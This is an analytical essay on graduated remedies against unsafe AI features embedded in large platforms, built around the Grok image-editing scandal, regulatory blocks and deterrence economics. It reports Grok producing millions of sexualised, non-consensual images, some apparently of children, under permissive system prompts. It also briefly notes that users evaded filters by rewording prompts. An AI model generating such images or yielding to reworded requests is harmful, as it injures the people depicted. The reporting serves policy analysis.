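# Graduated remedies for unsafe AI features inside large platforms

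## AI features inside large apps, and the Grok image-editing case

An embedded AI feature is an AI function inside a larger service that people also use for other things. Examples include a writing assistant in an email program and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. When such a feature causes harm, an authority could remove or block the whole service, but people who use it harmlessly would lose it too, and authorities seldom go that far. They also have lesser remedies (measures that stop, correct or punish a breach). They might order the company to switch off the feature, require a recall, impose fines that rise with each repeated breach, or bar the company from growing or launching new products until it fixes the problem.

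Embedding a harmful function in a larger app also makes it harder to catch with rules written for whole products. In January 2026 the British government was planning a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The technology minister, Liz Kendall, said the ban would cover only apps with no other purpose, and the chair of a parliamentary committee warned that it might therefore miss Grok, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). A similar gap opened in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but none of the three annual risk reports X has filed mentions Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the legal and technical ties between X and Grok and found that Grok comes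 in three variants. She concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

### Who can act, and to what end

The company can act fastest because it controls the model, the filters on users' requests and who has access. Apple and Google can delist an app from their stores, which prevents new users from installing it there but leaves the website running. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that neither had delisted Grok by late January 2026, although their policies prohibit apps that make such images. Regulators can investigate, demand changes and impose fines, within their statutory powers. Courts can issue injunctions, sometimes at the request of a regulator or a state's attorney general and, in some countries, a private foundation.

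Any of these bodies may want to stop a harm or punish it, and the two aims require different proof. To stop a harm, a court mainly has to know whether the feature can still cause it. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) barred Grok's developer, xAI, from generating certain sexual images. The judge did not need to decide whether xAI was itself liable for images its users had requested, because its control over the function was enough. Punishment concerns what has already happened. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports that Virginia sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok in November 2026 and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, though the number of violations has yet to be proven.

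Orders to stop and fines deter companies differently. If a company expects only an order to stop, it can launch an unsafe feature, keep what it earns until the order arrives, and then comply. If it expects only a fine, it may treat the fine as a cost and leave the feature running.

A sanction ladder, a set of remedies ordered by severity with rules for moving up and down, can combine both aims. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, described its powers in roughly this form when it opened an investigation into X. It can require a platform to take specific steps to comply with the law or repair the harm. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If the company still does not comply and the case is serious enough, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which would require advertisers or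 payment providers to withdraw from the platform or internet providers to block it. Ofcom calls this a significant intervention because of what people in the UK would lose, and a court may order it only where it is proportionate. Because these measures affect the whole platform, they bring back the original difficulty with embedded features.

### How image editing came to X

At the time of the case, xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) made Grok and owned X. People could use Grok through a separate phone app, on the website grok.com, or through X, where they could tag its public account in a post. According to the Amsterdam District Court, X offered an "Edit image with Grok" option on any picture, which took users to the Grok app or website, where a "Share on X" button let them send the result back to X.

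The court dates Musk's announcement of the editing feature to around 29 December 2025, the date usually given for the launch, but the roll-out was more gradual. X's mobile app had offered something similar since at least April, and the button had reached the web version by 26 December, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). Musk had promoted it the day before, in a post that appears in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). A user hovered over somebody's picture, clicked and typed the change they wanted, and the person in the picture received no notice.

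There was also public evidence of Grok's sexual output some seven months before the December launch. In May 2025, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that Grok would comply with requests on X such as "take off her clothes", and that summer xAI added a "spicy mode" to the standalone app, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). Virginia's complaint, as AsiaOne reports it, cites Grok's published system prompts, the standing instructions that guide the model. These included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites.

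The number of images rose sharply at the end of December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and nobody has shown how much of the surge they caused. But if they caused any of it, X was benefiting from the feature while it was doing the most damage.

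### The estimate of three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or about 190 a minute. It estimated that some 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had made and posted to X in that period, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the tool identified 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these shares up to the full 4.6 million, which gave 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children. Both totals are more precise than the sample supports. Sampling error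 should put the first within about 1% of the true count, but the second is based on only 101 images, so chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

More importantly, CCDH's definition of "sexualised", which Engadget quotes, covers not only photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or with sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a figure that Grok had generated from a text description. As The Journal noted, it also did not say how many of the images were made without the subject's consent. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images. The estimate also leaves out images people generated privately in the app or on the website, so in that respect it is too low.

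For a separate estimate, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexual images of women, at least 41% of all the images it had posted. They counted only women and meant the figure to be conservative, which explains some of the gap between their percentage and CCDH's 65%. Both teams reached totals in the millions using different methods, which is good evidence of the scale even if the exact numbers are disputed. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

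Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

### What the company changed in January

In its first official response, on 3 January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement offered no change to Grok ("CSAM" is child sexual abuse material). Grok's own account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what its makers knew or intended.

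xAI says it made the first technical change a day later. In a March 2026 letter that the Amsterdam District Court quotes, its lawyers wrote that xAI had strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of minors on or around 4 January. These safeguards included input filters, which reject certain classes of request. The CCDH estimate can't be used to check this claim because its sample combines days before and after the change.

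On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited image generation and editing through Grok to paying subscribers. The features had previously been free on X with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The company argued that subscribers are not anonymous. The number of images fell significantly, but the paywall only reduced the number of people who could make requests, without limiting what subscribers could request. Michigan Public also found that non-paying users could still make a few such requests before X prompted them to subscribe for $8 a month, and the standalone app needed no subscription. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

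The next change came on 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would "geoblock" the generation of such images on X, disabling the function in countries where the images are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement.

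In AI Forensics' samples, about half of the images that Grok's account generated between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was under 10%. The announced limits are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the second sample dates from the day before the announcement and the day itself. Earlier steps, or changes that X had made quietly, probably caused much of it.

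The 14 January limits applied to Grok on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that people could get far more explicit pictures from the Grok app and website. They could still post the results on X. The Guardian wrote on 16 January that it had turned photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had been able to post such material on X with no sign of moderation. The Amsterdam judgment reproduces this passage.

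xAI's lawyers date the last change of the month to "at least 20 January". From then on, they wrote, stringent safeguards against showing real people in revealing attire applied worldwide, to Grok within X, to its X account and to the chatbot at grok.com. Their list leaves out the standalone phone app, an omission that the judge in Amsterdam noticed. AI Forensics found that on 20 January Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals.

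Neither xAI nor X defended the images. X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The companies' lawyers later argued in the Amsterdam District Court that users generate the pictures and merely use Grok as a tool, and that a 100% guarantee against such images is technically impossible. Musk argued that the pressure on X amounted to censorship because rival products could do the same. The comparison has some merit, since Michigan Public notes that image tools from Google and OpenAI could also put people in bikinis, but those tools did not publish their output under the victim's own post. Probably no filter catches everything, but the share of revealing images on X fell from half to under a tenth in about two weeks, which suggests that much of the harm was preventable at launch.

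The changes did not satisfy the authorities. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into how X had added Grok to its service. The same day, the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) set out demands from a group of state attorneys general. They accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images, but wanted assurances that the safeguards would last.

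## Removing or blocking a whole app

There are three main ways to take a whole app out of use. App stores can delist it, internet providers can block it, and payment and advertising firms can stop dealing with it, but each measure leaves part of the service running.

Delisting an app usually stops both new installations and updates. Copies already on people's phones keep working, because a chatbot's model runs on the company's servers and the phone only sends requests to it. The chatbot's website also stays up, and Android users can still install the app from outside Google's store.

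In a network block, internet providers refuse to connect their customers to the service's web addresses. This cuts off the website and installed copies of the app, but only in the country concerned. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. A block also works poorly against an AI feature embedded in a larger platform. A provider can block grok.com without blocking x.com, but it cannot separate Grok's replies from the rest of X's encrypted traffic. To cut off Grok within X, an authority must either get X's cooperation or have all of X blocked.

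When payment firms and advertisers withdraw, the service stays online and its users may notice little, but the company loses income.

The business disruption measures in Britain's Online Safety Act include all of these, and the Act ranks them. A "service restriction order" binds payment firms or advertisers, and an "access restriction order" binds internet providers or app stores. Under Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), Ofcom can seek an interim access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail. For a full access restriction order, section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to name the firms it wants the court to bind and give evidence that they provide access to the service. The order affects only people in the UK, and Ofcom has pointed out that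 neither it nor the British courts can "close down" a website.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows a temporary suspension on narrower grounds. Under Article 51, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service for four weeks, which the court can extend. The infringement must be continuing, cause serious harm and involve a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must also have first required the company's management to produce a plan for ending the infringement. For a very large platform such as X, the European Commission must exhaust its own powers before it can ask the regulator in the platform's home country (Ireland, for X) to go to court.

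### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Data protection authorities acted against a whole AI app a year before the Grok case. The app was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular around the world in January 2025. Its app and website offered little besides the chatbot, so there was no larger platform to disrupt.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. The order was addressed to DeepSeek and not to internet providers, so it did not itself block the website.

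South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission used only delisting against DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek accepted the suspension, which stopped new users from downloading the app from 15 February. Existing users could keep using it, and the website stayed available. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its app from the German stores or stop sending users' data unlawfully to China. When the company did neither, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Apple and Google then had to review the report, but they could decide whether to delist the app.

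All three authorities were concerned with what happened to users' data, not with stopping harmful output. The cases still show that authorities will act against a whole AI app within weeks after it becomes popular when little else depends on the app.

### The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. They were the first countries to block it, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

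The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) tried warnings before it blocked Grok. It sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January requiring technical safeguards and moderation, according to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026). In its replies on 7 and 9 January, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. MCMC decided that this did not deal with risks from the tool's design, and it imposed the block two days after the second reply.

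The block lasted 12 days. MCMC lifted it on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's explanation that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. MCMC had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

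Indonesia kept its block on Grok for three weeks, until 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Jahangir's *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (2026) reports that the communications ministry also wanted changes to content moderation and formal registration as an electronic system provider. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* reports that X sent the minister a letter listing what it had done, including stronger technical protection, restricted access to some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. In the same article, Alexander Sabar, the ministry's head of digital monitoring, said officials would verify and keep testing these measures and would cut off access again if violations continued.

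Both governments named Grok as the target and left X itself available. MCMC's closing statement referred to "the use of the Grok application on the X platform", so MCMC meant to cover the version embedded in X as well as the separate chatbot. For the reason given above, internet providers could not have blocked the embedded version without X's help.

In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, Trajano (2026) says all three governments made these decisions quickly partly because they already had the legal powers and technical routines from blocking pornography, gambling or illegal sales online. Trajano also warns that a ban in one country can push users towards VPNs or less regulated services.

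It is hard to say how much the blocks changed. X announced its limits on editing pictures of real people four days after Indonesia acted, but Ofcom had already opened its investigation, and Apple also pressed X that month. The blocks did secure written commitments from X within weeks, which MCMC's notices had not done.

### Apple's private warning

In January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the images. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, they argued that the stores' rules already prohibited such content. They wrote that X plainly knew what was happening and that its response was negligent "at best". They also argued that leaving Grok up would undermine Apple and Google's claim that their stores are safer than downloading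 apps directly, which the companies use in public and in court to defend their control over app distribution. The senators accused both companies of a double standard because, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, they had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement.

Advocacy groups made the same demand. The case for urgency rested on the harm to the people in the images. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), a later letter about "nudify" apps in general, includes a middle school student's account of classmates who were scared to come to school after AI-made nude pictures of pupils circulated.

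Apple said nothing in public, but it answered the three senators in a letter dated 30 January. NBC News later obtained the letter, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes it. Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage. It had found that both apps violated its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better content moderation.

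The developer submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". The developer then submitted new versions of both X and Grok. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store", according to the letter quoted in Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*. After further discussion and changes, Apple approved a later version. Some reports, including The Next Web's summary, say Grok passed on its second attempt, but the letter describes two rejections before the approval.

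Apple's explicit threat of removal therefore concerned the standalone Grok app, which the limits of 14 January had not covered. Apple could treat the chatbot and the social network separately because they were separate products in its store. If Grok had existed only as a button inside X, Apple could still have rejected updates to X, but as a last resort it would have had to threaten to remove the whole network.

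The Next Web suggests that Apple's pressure explains the changes xAI made in January, such as the paywall and the geoblocking. It may explain some of them, but the published extracts do not date the individual rejections, and several governments were making similar demands in the same weeks. NBC News found that people could still get round some restrictions by rewording their prompts, but heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports that such images had not reappeared on January's scale.

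### Is removal rare because it is drastic?

By Jahangir's count, authorities in at least eight countries had taken some action over Grok by late January. Most had opened inquiries or issued warnings. None of the authorities described here removed or blocked X.

The usual explanation is that cutting off a whole platform does too much damage to people who have done nothing wrong. Ofcom gave this reason itself in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, which said that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that Ofcom was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. The cases fit this explanation, since authorities blocked or delisted chatbots fairly readily but left the social network alone.

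In one notable exception, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked all of X from 30 August to 8 October 2024, after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and left itself without a legal representative in the country. Millions of Brazilians lost the service. X then complied with the orders, appointed a representative and paid its fines. A court can therefore be willing to cut off millions of users, at least when a company openly refuses to obey it. In January 2026 X was promising to cooperate, which made a block harder to justify.

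In other cases, the obstacle has been the law rather than the harm to other users. Ofcom spent months pursuing a suicide forum cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK. It fined the provider £950,000 and began preparing a court application to block the site, according to Antoniou, a legal academic at the University of Essex. The forum then blocked the vast majority of British users itself. In July 2026, Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that it had no further legal route, because a court can order a block only while a breach continues. The same condition would help X. If X adds a filter before Ofcom gets to court, Ofcom has to show that the filter is not enough. If X later weakens the filter, Ofcom has to start again.

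Scope is another limit. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with each other on the service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography. So on the main complaint Ofcom could seek a block only against X, where it would affect the most bystanders, and not against the chatbot that Malaysia and Indonesia had cut off. Parliament has since created powers to bring AI-generated illegal content within the Act through secondary legislation, as Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*

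Ofcom wants some of these limits relaxed. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, wrote to a House of Lords committee in October 2026. His letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), suggested letting Ofcom seek an order even after a service has withdrawn from the UK, since the site could easily return. Ofcom would also like a lower threshold for interim orders, which now need nearly as much evidence as full ones. Because going to court is slow, Griffiths also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a company to act in urgent cases.

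Smith, a lawyer who has long criticised the Act, is wary of such changes. He reports the complaint that Ofcom's enforcement is a "paper tiger", but argues that a regulator should not have a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use on any company that displeases it. Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and so do users, whose freedom of expression is affected when platforms remove content to comply. This is a good argument for clear grounds and a right of appeal, but a weaker one against acting quickly, because a short-term order against one function would restrict far less speech than a block on X.

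Commercial interest is a plausible explanation for the app stores' restraint, since they face neither a court procedure nor a statutory test. Apple and Google take commission on many of the subscriptions sold inside apps, and from 9 January X was selling access to Grok's image tools by subscription. Apple also risked worsening a legal dispute with Musk. In August 2025 he accused it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in its store rankings and threatened to sue, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. His companies sued later that month, and removing Grok would have given them another grievance. None of this proves that money or litigation was the deciding factor, and Apple did reject Grok twice. But how quickly the stores removed the immigration apps suggests that they are less reluctant when the developer is small and the request comes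 from the American government. Critics quoted by heise online also think that Apple would have been stricter with a start-up.

American political pressure also discourages foreign regulators from blocking a whole app. Many politicians in Washington regard British and European online safety laws as overreach, as Smith notes, and Trajano describes a row between the American and British governments over a possible British ban. A government that blocked X would have to expect retaliation, perhaps over trade. It is hard to tell whether this influenced Ofcom, which has cited only legal and free-expression reasons. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked a chatbot despite this risk, though doing so was less provocative than blocking X would have been.

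The harm to other users explains much of the restraint towards X, but it does not explain why the suicide forum was not blocked or why Apple left Grok in its store.

### Whether an unused threat still works

The prospect of a measure can also change conduct, even if no one carries it out. Apple's warning is the best example in the Grok case, because the developer kept revising the app until Apple was satisfied, and Apple never removed it. The suicide forum shut out most British users while Ofcom was preparing to go to court, but stayed open to the rest of the world.

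Ofcom's power to seek a block on X has been a much more distant threat. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows the investigation still open in October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. X did make one immediate change when Ofcom raised a concern, closing a gap that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. But to get a full blocking order, Ofcom would have to satisfy a court that X was in continuing breach. To get an interim order, it would need to show only that a breach was likely and that the harm was too serious to wait for the end of the investigation, though Griffiths says this takes similar evidence in practice. Apple, by contrast, needed nobody's permission, could act the same day, and could remove the app it was threatening without touching X, so the company had reason to believe Apple would carry out its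 threat.

Apple's threat could push xAI to repair Grok after the harm had occurred, but because the threat was secret, other developers could not take it into account when they decided what to release.

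## How a series of rising sanctions deters

A threat can affect a company's decision to release a feature only if the company knows about the threat in advance, believes the authority would carry it out, and expects to lose more from the sanction than it would gain from the feature. The economics of deterrence starts from the last condition.

### The expected cost of a breach

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending the same time and money on something else. They weigh the punishment by the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a sanction deters a breach when

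p × F > G

where p is the probability of the sanction, F is what it would cost the company, and G is what the company gains from the breach. In an example from Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain loss of $100.

A company faces a sanction only if somebody notices the breach, the authority proves it, and the authority then decides to impose the sanction. If each of these happens four times out of five, the chance of a sanction is only about 50%. The breach was easy to notice in the Grok case because Grok posted its pictures in public, so most of the doubt was about what the authorities could prove and what they were willing to do. Breaches by an AI feature that people use in private would be harder to notice.

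Doubling the probability or the penalty has the same effect on the expected penalty, p × F, and raising the penalty costs the state less than hiring more investigators. But Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. He showed that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. A guaranteed loss of 60 would deter such a company more than a one-in-ten chance of losing 600.

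Some evidence suggests that managers lean this way. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes role-playing experiments in which business people took riskier decisions in small groups than alone. In other experiments, groups went ahead with dangerous products despite very strong evidence against them. Coffee thinks the groups may simply have been too optimistic, but optimism would weaken a rare, heavy penalty just as much. The experiments are old and artificial, so they give only modest support for small, likely sanctions over large, rare ones.

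The probability of a sanction also depends on how hard the authority looks for breaches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled AI companies racing to market under the supervision of private inspectors. A company caught behaving unsafely has to slow down and may lose the race. Companies can see how good their inspector is before they decide how to behave, and a high enough detection rate can lead all of them to behave safely. But if the government pays inspectors only for the breaches they catch, good inspectors lose income by deterring breaches, and they stop investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss something they should have found.

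Delay weakens a sanction in two ways. First, a fine costs a company less if it is paid later. If the company can earn 10% a year on its capital, a fine of 100 due in three years costs it only about 75 today. For the same reason, as Coffee points out, paying in instalments makes a fine smaller unless the court adds interest. Second, delay increases G, because the feature keeps earning money until the authority acts.

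### Why one very large penalty is not enough

Penalties need to provide marginal deterrence as well as a high enough p × F, which means that a worse breach must carry a heavier penalty. A legislature could keep p × F high by setting an enormous penalty for every breach and spending little on enforcement, but the penalty would then give offenders no reason to choose a lesser breach over a worse one. As Stigler put it, if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000".

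Suppose an image tool would earn a company 30 with weak filters and 45 with no filters, and both versions are illegal and carry the same expected fine of 20. The company will release the version with no filters. To make it prefer weak filters, the expected fine for having none must be more than 15 higher than the fine for weak ones, because the company earns 15 more without filters. A flat fine likewise gives a company no reason to end a breach on the second day rather than the sixtieth. A periodic penalty, charged for each day the company disobeys an order, gives it a reason to stop sooner.

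Stigler also argued for starting with light penalties, because a first offence may be close to an accident, with little chance of repetition, and heavy punishment costs the state money. With each further offence, the authority learns more about how inclined the offender is to break the law. This reasoning justifies lighter treatment for a company whose filter failed in a way nobody expected, but it is a much weaker excuse for one that released a feature after months of public evidence about what it could do.

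Fines can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, a limit Coffee calls the "deterrence trap". For example, a company worth $10 million might stand to gain $1 million from an offence with an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be at least $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain. The company can't pay that much, so threatening it with $50 million would not deter it any further.

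The law often caps fines below what the largest platforms could pay. If a feature brought in an extra 2% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, even Ofcom's maximum fine of 10% would deter the company only if it saw at least a one-in-five chance of having to pay.

Large fines also hurt people who had no part in the decision, an effect Coffee calls "overspill". Shareholders bear the loss first, and courts hesitate to impose a penalty that falls on the innocent. Forty years later, Coffee (2021) complained that cash fines now seem mainly to push share prices up instead. Perhaps investors had feared something worse. Coffee still favoured an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares. This dilutes existing shareholders' stakes, which would give large investors a reason to watch managers.

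Managers may have different incentives from the company. In another of Coffee's examples, breaking the law carries a 40% risk of getting caught, which is too high for the company. But the manager in charge has a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target if the division obeys the law, so that manager may well break it. This was probably less of a problem in the Grok case, since Musk controlled the company and promoted the editing button himself. It matters more where a product team has to meet a growth target while someone else worries about fines.

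### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known design for a sanction ladder comes from a 1992 book by Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. They drew it as a pyramid because they expected the authority to settle most cases at the bottom. The authority begins by explaining the rule and trying to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it moves to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence (Regulatory Frontlines, *brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate*, 2020). When the firm complies, the authority moves back down the pyramid.

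A series of rising sanctions is a form of tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the firm and the regulator both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. A regulator playing tit for tat starts out cooperative, punishes cheating immediately and forgives a firm that returns to compliance. It loses only one round to a firm that always cheats, and it keeps the benefits of cooperation with all other firms.

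Braithwaite reached the same policy from fieldwork in which he interviewed executives and watched inspectors work. Where the authorities never prosecuted, nursing homes still often agreed to costly improvements, and managers said they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. Treating such people as cheats insults them and wastes their goodwill. But firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion, so the regulator also needs sanctions it can use when persuasion fails.

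Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a drastic sanction cannot deter firms on its own. If an authority's only sanction is to close a business, it can use that sanction only against the very worst offenders. Every other firm knows this and can ignore the threat. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an earlier statement of the argument, Braithwaite described the successful regulator as a "benign big gun" that can speak softly because it has severe sanctions, "and crucially, a hierarchy of lesser sanctions".

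In game theory, a threat is credible if the authority would be willing to carry it out once somebody defied it. This depends largely on who else gets hurt. Becker observed that a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state, so society as a whole loses very little, while most other punishments also hurt third parties. Blocking a whole app is an extreme case, because it hurts millions of users. The authority can more credibly threaten a fine, or the suspension of a single feature if that would hurt the company much more than it would hurt everyone else.

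Proposals for AI regulation have used similar steps. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that a supervisor of the most capable models could publicly name developers that break safety rules, fine them, and in very serious cases shut them out of the market or revoke their licences. One such case would be a company that repeatedly released dangerous models and ignored explicit instructions. The list has no step between fines and exclusion that stops one function and leaves the rest running. For an AI feature inside a social network, that gap would recreate the problem of the drastic sanction.

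### A worked example

Suppose a company is thinking of releasing an unsafe AI feature inside a popular app. The feature would earn the company 40 before the authority could stop it, and would do another 100 of harm if the authority then left it running. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but they show how the conditions relate to each other.

The authority could ban the whole app. This would prevent 100 of harm but deprive the public of messages, business and entertainment worth 300, so the authority won't do it. The company would lose 1,000 from a ban, but it knows the authority won't impose one, so it can ignore the threat.

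The authority could instead suspend the feature. The public then loses 5 and the company loses 60, counting lost income and the work of rebuilding the feature. Giving up 5 to prevent a loss of 100 is clearly worthwhile, so the company believes the threat. But the threat deters the release only if 60 × p is greater than 40, so p must be above two thirds. If the company thinks it has an even chance of avoiding suspension, it will release the feature and expect to gain 10.

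The two-thirds threshold is too low because it is based on the feature earning 40 whether or not the authority acts. A feature that nobody stops keeps earning, and if it would earn 80 in that case, the company is deterred only when the chance of suspension is above 80%.

Now add a second, heavier step that bars the company from launching any new AI features for six months. This is an activity restriction, a limit on a firm's growth or new products until it corrects a failing. Suppose it costs the public 20 and the company 200.

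| Measure | Cost to the public | Cost to the company | Would the authority use it? | Chance needed to deter release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the whole app | 300 | 1,000 | No | 4%, but the actual chance is zero |
| Suspension of the feature | 5 | 60 | Yes | 67% |
| Suspension and a six-month launch ban | 25 | 260 | Yes, if the harm is continuing | 15% |

The obvious use of the second step is to make the company obey the first. Without it, a company that ignores the suspension avoids a loss of 60 and risks nothing. The threat of a launch ban will make the company obey if it sees more than a 30% chance that defiance will lead to the ban. The authority has good reason to impose the ban, since the feature is still doing harm and stopping it is well worth a loss of 20.

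However, this alone does not deter the original release. A company that plans to obey the suspension never reaches the second step, so it still weighs 40 against 60 × p. A heavier step deters the release only if the company can reach it without disobeying, for instance because the authority suspended another of its features last year or because it skipped a required safety test. If every sanction included the launch ban, a 15% chance of being sanctioned would be enough to deter the release. If three in ten did, the average cost of a sanction would be 120, and the company would have to expect a one-in-three chance of being sanctioned.

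But the threat is harder to believe when the company has already obeyed. The harm has stopped, so the authority would spend 20 of public money without preventing anything in the present case. It will do so only if it cares how companies behave in future cases, or if a rule obliges it to. This is a strong reason to write the rules for moving up the ladder in advance rather than leave every step to the authority's discretion.

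Acting faster can deter as much as a heavier sanction. If the feature earns its 40 evenly over ten months and the authority suspends it after two, the company has made only 8. Even if nothing else changes, a 13% probability of the same suspension is then enough to deter the release, slightly lower than the probability required with the much heavier combined sanction.

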